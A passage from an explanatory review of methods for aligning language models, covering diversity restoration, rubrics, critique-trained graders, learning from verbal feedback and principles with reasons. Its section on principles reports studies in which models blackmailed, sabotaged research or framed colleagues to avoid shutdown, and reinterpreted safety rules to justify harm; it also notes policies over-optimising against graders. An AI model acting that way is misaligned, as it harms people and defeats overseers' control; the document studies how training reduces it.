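Slocum and colleagues tested the method by training a Mistral model on HH-RLHF. It gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often and soon produces nonsense. The result is some evidence for amplification, since the labels stayed the same while the weight on variety changed. On hard school maths problems, a model trained with the method solved 10% more than one trained with DPO when each had 128 attempts. DPO was better on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually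 works. Quality fell as τ rose, so the best setting was well below the one that would match the annotators' shares.

Springer and colleagues address narrowing during supervised fine-tuning. During pretraining, their model learns to write a short description of a document, such as its topic and setting, before the document itself. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer from a description but does not adjust how it generates one. When a user asks for a story, the model therefore first draws a description from the wide range it learned in pretraining. On stories, the method closed about 85% of the diversity gap between a 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model. It requires adding descriptions to the pretraining data, so a developer cannot simply apply it to a finished model.

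Both methods increase variety within one model, but they may not make different models less alike. If several developers pretrain on much the same text and each restores the variety in that text, their models will offer users the same range of answers.

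## Feedback that carries more than a score

Changing the prompt or the training objective can make better use of existing labels, but developers have to collect richer feedback to get information that annotators never recorded. The table sorts the main formats by what each adds to a plain comparison.

| Format | What it adds | How it enters training | Where it becomes a number |
|---|---|---|---|
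| Scores per criterion | Which qualities a response has | A reward model predicts each score | In a weighted sum |
| Marks on parts of a response | Where the fault is | Each part gets its own reward | At each part |
| Rubric | Which criteria count, and how much | A grader checks each item | In the total of points |
| Written critique | Criterion, location and reason | It trains a grader or goes into the prompt | In the grader's verdict, if there is one |
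| Principles with reasons | Why a behaviour is right, including in new cases | The model reads about them or imitates examples | Only if a judge scores answers by them |

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, so most of this detail is eventually reduced to a number. The formats differ in how much the detail can influence training before that happens.

### Criteria, marks and rubrics

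Suppose annotators score answers to the rice question from 1 to 5 on accuracy and on brevity. A long, accurate answer gets 5 and 2, and a short, false one gets 2 and 5. A reward model can learn to predict both scores, but the policy still needs a single reward, which is usually a weighted sum:

r = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · brevity.

With weights of 0.5 each, the answers tie at 3.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the accurate answer wins 4.4 to 2.6. The developer now chooses the weights openly and can change them without collecting new labels.

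Separate scores only partly solve the problem of correlated features. If every accurate answer in the data is also long, a model can still learn to predict accuracy scores by measuring length.

Marks on parts of a response show where its faults are. Each step t has its own advantage A_t rather than one shared across the response, so training can discourage the claim that rice keeps for ten days without affecting the sound advice on reheating. Reliable marks are expensive because someone has to check every step. *STRIDE* argues that this cost has confined the method to a few narrow subjects, and that cheaper automatic marks are often wrong. An annotator can also edit the response. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, classifies edits as prescriptive feedback because changing "ten days" to a safe figure shows both the fault and its correction.

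A rubric fixes the criteria and their weights before anyone grades an answer. A rubric for the rice question might give 6 points for a safe storage time, 2 for answering in the first sentence and 2 for leaving out advice nobody asked for. The answer that hesitates, gives ten days and adds two paragraphs on reheating scores 2, for answering in the first sentence. Correcting the storage time would raise its score to 8, and cutting the extra paragraphs would raise it to 4, but removing the hesitant opening would not change it.

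Developers can also derive a rubric from a broader document. *From Constitutions to Control* turns a constitution into rubric items and estimates a starting weight for each from an AI judge's preferences. In experiments on political views and on the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, changing one weight had a predictable effect on the behaviour it targeted and little effect on the others. But a rubric rewards only what someone has listed, and once every answer earns nearly full marks, the scores differ too little to guide training.

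### Ratings, preferences and reasons on the same answers

Datasets usually differ in their prompts and annotators as well as their feedback format, which makes it hard to tell how much the format matters. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting several kinds of feedback on the same pairs of responses. Annotators rated each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which response was better, marked the preference as slight, ordinary or strong, and wrote a justification. At least three people judged most pairs.

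The researchers used 6,766 of these pairs to train reward models, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. To use the strength of a preference, they multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by a number m:

loss = −m · log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

where m is 1 for a slight preference, 2 for an ordinary one and 3 for a strong one. A strong preference therefore counts as much as three copies of a slight one. To use the justifications, they trained a model to read both responses, write an explanation and name the winner. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

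| Feedback used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings on five criteria | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0% |
| Winner only | 91.5% |
| Winner, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7% |
| Written justification and winner | 88.1% |
| Winner only, written as text | 90.0% |

Ratings and weighted preferences did about equally well, and combining them helped. The two formats contain partly different information: when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Ratings on the four other criteria did not improve accuracy. But RewardBench tests only whether a model can pick the better response overall, not whether it can detect, for example, that one is too long.

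The last two rows are the fairest test of the justifications, because both models read the responses together and write out a verdict. The model trained to explain its choice was less accurate overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn why one response is better without people's explanations, and that this works better than following them. The model with justifications scored higher, 82.2% against 80.0%, on the category closest to the training data, which tests whether a model can tell good general answers from better ones. On maths and code it scored 84.9% against 90.9%. Explanations of what makes a good general answer may be a poor guide to checking a proof. Wang and colleagues also caution that the dataset is small and that more structured justifications might give a different result.

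Ratings had one clear advantage that accuracy does not measure, which is that a model trained on them predicts scores with a fixed meaning. The scores fall between 0 and 4, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. The best model trained on preferences gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are useful only for comparing answers to the same prompt.

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* reaches a similar conclusion about justifications with a different method. It measured how much binary preferences, scores and written comments each contribute to predicting the combined preference in HelpSteer3. The binary labels supplied most of the information, and the other formats added only a little. This test favours binary labels because its target was itself a preference. The survey acknowledges that the value of feedback depends on the goal, and reports that written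 comments helped to explain the size of scores and why annotators disagreed.

### Training a grader on critiques

A grader that predicts winners well on a fixed benchmark may still fail once a policy starts to exploit its mistakes. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested written feedback under these conditions on two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment research project.

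A stronger model stood in for the human expert: Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each piece and then scored it from 0 to 100. A copy of the weaker model served as an everyday grader, and training repeated three steps:

1. Train the policy on the grader's scores.
2. Stop and ask the expert to judge new work from the policy.
3. Update the grader with the expert's feedback.

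Asking the expert to score every attempt, on the order of 100,000 of them, raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the best achievable and measured every other method against them:

gap recovered = (score after training − starting score) / (best score − starting score).

For stories, recovering 80% of the gap therefore means a gain of about 31 points.

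| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with the expert's instructions, no feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rewriting the policy's prompt using feedback | 0% | 25% |
| Grader with a rubric based on feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Grader fine-tuned on critiques, fewer samples | about 80% | 100% |
| Grader fine-tuned on critiques, more samples | 100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning the grader to reproduce the expert's full critiques and scores worked best. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, and the whole gap with 3 times fewer. For plans, it recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer.

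Putting the feedback into the grader's prompt required fewer expert judgements but was much less effective. Rubrics used about 50 times fewer judgements for stories and 30 times fewer for plans. Nearly all of their benefit came in the first round, and later the grader gave almost every story close to full marks. For plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions. Adding a few complete examples of the expert's grading to the prompt mostly failed, although using separate examples for each story topic closed about 35% of the gap. Choosing examples where the grader's scores were most uncertain, or differed most from the expert's, did not help either.

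To find out what the critiques contributed, Ye and Benton trained another story grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgements as in the largest critique experiment. The policy over-optimised against this grader within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought the grader's scores back into line with the expert's, but the agreement soon collapsed again. A grader that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that learned from both critiques and scores. To train the critique-only grader, they showed it the expert's comments, let it write its own judgement and score, and fine-tuned it to produce that judgement without the comments.

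This is good evidence that critiques can make a grader harder to exploit. But the graders trained on critiques also wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, while the score-only grader produced a number directly, so some of the difference may come from the extra reasoning. A fairer test would let a grader reason first but reward it only for matching the expert's scores.

The savings come from training through a grader instead of having the expert judge every attempt. The expert wrote critiques in both cases, so a 20-fold saving shows the value of training a grader, not that one critique is worth 20 scores.

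Updating the feedback mattered, as well as putting it in writing. Ye and Benton restarted the story policy from scratch with graders from different rounds. A grader that had seen only the original model's stories could not recover the full gap, but graders from the next two rounds could. A critique explains the faults in the work it addresses, and a policy keeps developing new faults as it trains.

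Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and studied two tasks. The expert provided both the feedback and the final scores, so the results show how well the policy learned to please that expert, but not whether people would enjoy the stories or researchers would use the plans.

### Learning from comments without a reward model

In Ye and Benton's method, the policy receives only the grader's score, not the critiques. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the policy the comments themselves.

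Their method collects responses and comments, places each comment before its prompt, and trains the model to produce the response that received it. The model learns what kind of answer earns "clear and correct" and what kind earns "incoherent". A user or developer can then put a favourable comment before a new prompt. If c is the comment, the ideal result is

π(y | x, c) ∝ starting policy(y | x) × P(c | x, y).

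Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. A reviewer would call 60% of correct answers and 5% of wrong answers "clear and correct". With that comment before the prompt, the model should answer correctly 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04) = 75% of the time.

The formula has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF, with a KL weight of 1 and log P(c | x, y) as the reward. The reward is still a number, but it depends on the comment. Nobody has to score a mixed comment, and the model can learn from unfavourable comments too.

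Luo and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning method that compares the rewards of several attempts at the same prompt.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Imitating correct responses only | 30.4% |
| Comments on a fixed set of responses | 28.8% |
| The same, then comments on new responses | 38.7% |
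| GRPO on scores | 38.4% |

The model learned what the comments meant. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it was right 68.5% of the time after a favourable comment and 17.1% after a harshly negative one. Comments in the style of an ordinary user also worked, though accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower than with those in the style of a professional reviewer.

Comments about length made training unstable. When the model trained on new responses with praise for conciseness placed before the prompt, its answers kept getting shorter. The likely cause is a loop in which short answers earn more praise for being short. Removing comments about length stopped this.

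The experiment still used scores. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the comments and scored each response, and Luo and colleagues used those scores to pick the favourable comments. They also kept only prompts that had produced both correct and incorrect responses. Moreover, a right-or-wrong reward already captures most of what matters in mathematics. Matching GRPO there shows that training on comments can work as well as training on scores, but not that the model learned anything the scores leave out.

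### Comments that change the next attempt

*STRIDE* keeps the right-or-wrong reward and uses comments to help the model find correct answers. It trains two models together: a generator that solves problems and a verifier that comments on each step. When the generator fails, the verifier's comments identify the first faulty step. The generator then tries again from that step with access to the comment, and also from each earlier step. Training rewards a new attempt only if its final answer is correct.

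Comments and restarts help most on problems where every attempt fails, since a right-or-wrong reward alone teaches the model nothing there. With this help, the generator reached a correct answer 6.8% of the time on problems it had never solved unaided, which gave training some correct answers to reinforce.

A Qwen model trained with STRIDE averaged 51.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO. TANGO, an earlier method that turns a verifier's comments into scores for each step, reached 46.1%. The gains for a Llama model were smaller, with 36.0% for STRIDE, 33.5% for TANGO and 32.3% for GRPO. The verifiers in STRIDE and TANGO were about equally accurate, so the difference between these two methods probably comes from how they used the comments.

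A further experiment separated the effect of the comments from that of the restarts.

| Where new attempts began | Comments shown | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No restarts | No | 74.6% |
| First faulty step | No | 74.8% |
| First faulty step | Yes | 78.5% |
| Every step up to the fault | No | 79.1% |
| Every step up to the fault | Yes | 84.6% |

Comments added 3.7 points with one restart and 5.5 with several. Without comments, more restarts added 4.3 points, so much of the improvement came from location alone. Adding a score for each step to the full method lowered accuracy to 82.6%.

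Bad comments did little damage because they were not used to set the reward. Even with a verifier that had not been trained for the task, accuracy was 75.2%, slightly above GRPO. This protection requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for a story or personal advice. It is incomplete even in mathematics, because a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning still earns full reward.

### Principles that come with reasons

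Critiques give reasons for judgements of particular responses. Developers can also state general principles and explain why they matter. The previous version of Anthropic's constitution was a list of separate principles. The January 2026 version explains the behaviour Anthropic wants from the Claude models, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes the hypothesis behind this approach, which is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do when no rule applies.

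OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version groups its guidance under five values, including honesty and care for the people affected. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version explains existing principles more clearly and drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

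These documents describe what the companies intend, which may differ from what their models do. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. The text may also leave out the most important reasoning. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

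Most of the research on whether reasons help comes from Anthropic and measures how models behave under temptation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a fictional workplace where they could reach their goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this 22% of the time.

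The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate to 15%. They then generated new examples under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in these examples made the same choice but explained why more often, and the rate fell to about 3%. Examples in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set of temptation examples with about 28 times as much text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

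This comparison comes close to testing reasons directly, since the choice stayed the same. But the instructions also encouraged honesty, openness and deference to people, so the new examples may have been better in several ways. Claude wrote the reasons, so the result does not show that annotators' explanations would work equally well. Kutasov and colleagues note that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and that these methods cannot replace sound rewards.

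Li and colleagues tested the effect of reasons more cleanly. They first trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that gave different explanations for the same tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these tastes by a preference for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those tastes. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions.

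The cheese examples pose the same problem as accuracy and length in a reward model's training data, but here a stated reason separated the two explanations. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to present the behaviour as following from the value, and that including both together was not enough.

In tests like those at Anthropic, training on documents about the principles and then on ordinary conversations cut one Qwen model's rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%, and another's from 54% to 7%. Training on conversations that included reasoning, but without the documents, cut the rates to 48% and 14%. For the second model, the advantage of the documents nearly disappeared once there were enough training conversations.

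Li and colleagues extended a list of five rules with either the reasons behind each rule or many more detailed rules, keeping the two versions the same length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but reasons were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In one model, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with reasons. In the other, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The results support the hypothesis behind Anthropic's constitution, but they also support writing more thorough rules.

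A model might also learn to apply whatever principles it is given. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about principles supplied with the prompt. On principles absent from training, five such models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons against models that only had the principles in their instructions, and 66.8% to 86.9% against models prompted to reflect on them. A hospital and a bank could then use the same model with different principles, and both could read its reasoning.

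Other methods turn the principles back into labels. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives principles from people's own reasons and values. A language model then uses these principles to criticise and revise answers and to choose between pairs of answers. DPO trains on those choices. The reasons affect which answer is chosen, but the DPO training data includes only the choice.

### The price and reliability of reasons

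The most obvious objection to richer feedback is the expert time and computation it requires. The smallest of Ye and Benton's successful story experiments began with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 in each round. If a human expert needed 15 minutes for each critique, the first batch alone would take 750 hours. That is far less than the 25,000 hours needed to judge 100,000 attempts, but far more than most teams would devote to one writing task. Smaller batches may not work, because fine-tuning the grader on only a few critiques made it agree less with the expert than before. Grading also takes more computation. Wang and colleagues note that a reward model needs about as much computation as generating one token, while a model that explains its verdict may generate hundreds.

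Written reasons can also be wrong. An annotator who believes that cooked rice keeps for a month might criticise a correct answer as "far too cautious". A mistaken click mislabels one pair of answers, but a grader could learn a mistaken rule from this comment and apply it to many answers. However, a reviewer who reads the comment can spot the error, which is impossible with a click.

Rationalisations in annotators' comments are hard to spot. An annotator who chose an answer for its friendly tone may sincerely write that it was more accurate, and a grader trained on that comment will learn the wrong criterion. This may partly explain why the justifications in *HelpSteer2-Preference* did not help, although the study did not test whether they were the annotators' real reasons. One way to test this would be to show annotators the same pair of answers with the tone changed.

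When a language model writes the critiques, its biases replace those of the annotators. Wang and colleagues found a small position bias in people, who preferred the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, and cite much larger position biases in GPT-4 and Claude. They also found signs that a judge model's preferences carry over to models trained on its labels. On test questions with answers supplied by people, their best reward model came within 2.2 points of a competing model that was probably trained on GPT-4's judgements. On questions with answers supplied by GPT-4, the competing model was ahead by 11 to 19 points. Written critiques make such a judge's standards easier to inspect, but do not bring them closer to what people want.

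Finally, even an honest and accurate critique gives one person's view. Ye and Benton's expert for stories had instructions to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings, so the policy learned to avoid them, even if other readers enjoy them. If all 100 annotators in the bank account example wrote down their reasons, the developer would see what they disagreed about but would still have to choose a rule for combining their preferences.

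Developers also learn less about disagreement from written reasons if they discard the disputed pairs. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair. They dropped 10% of pairs because even those judgements were far apart, and another 22% because the average showed no clear preference. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The remaining labels were easier to learn from, but the training data no longer included many of the disputes that written reasons could have explained.
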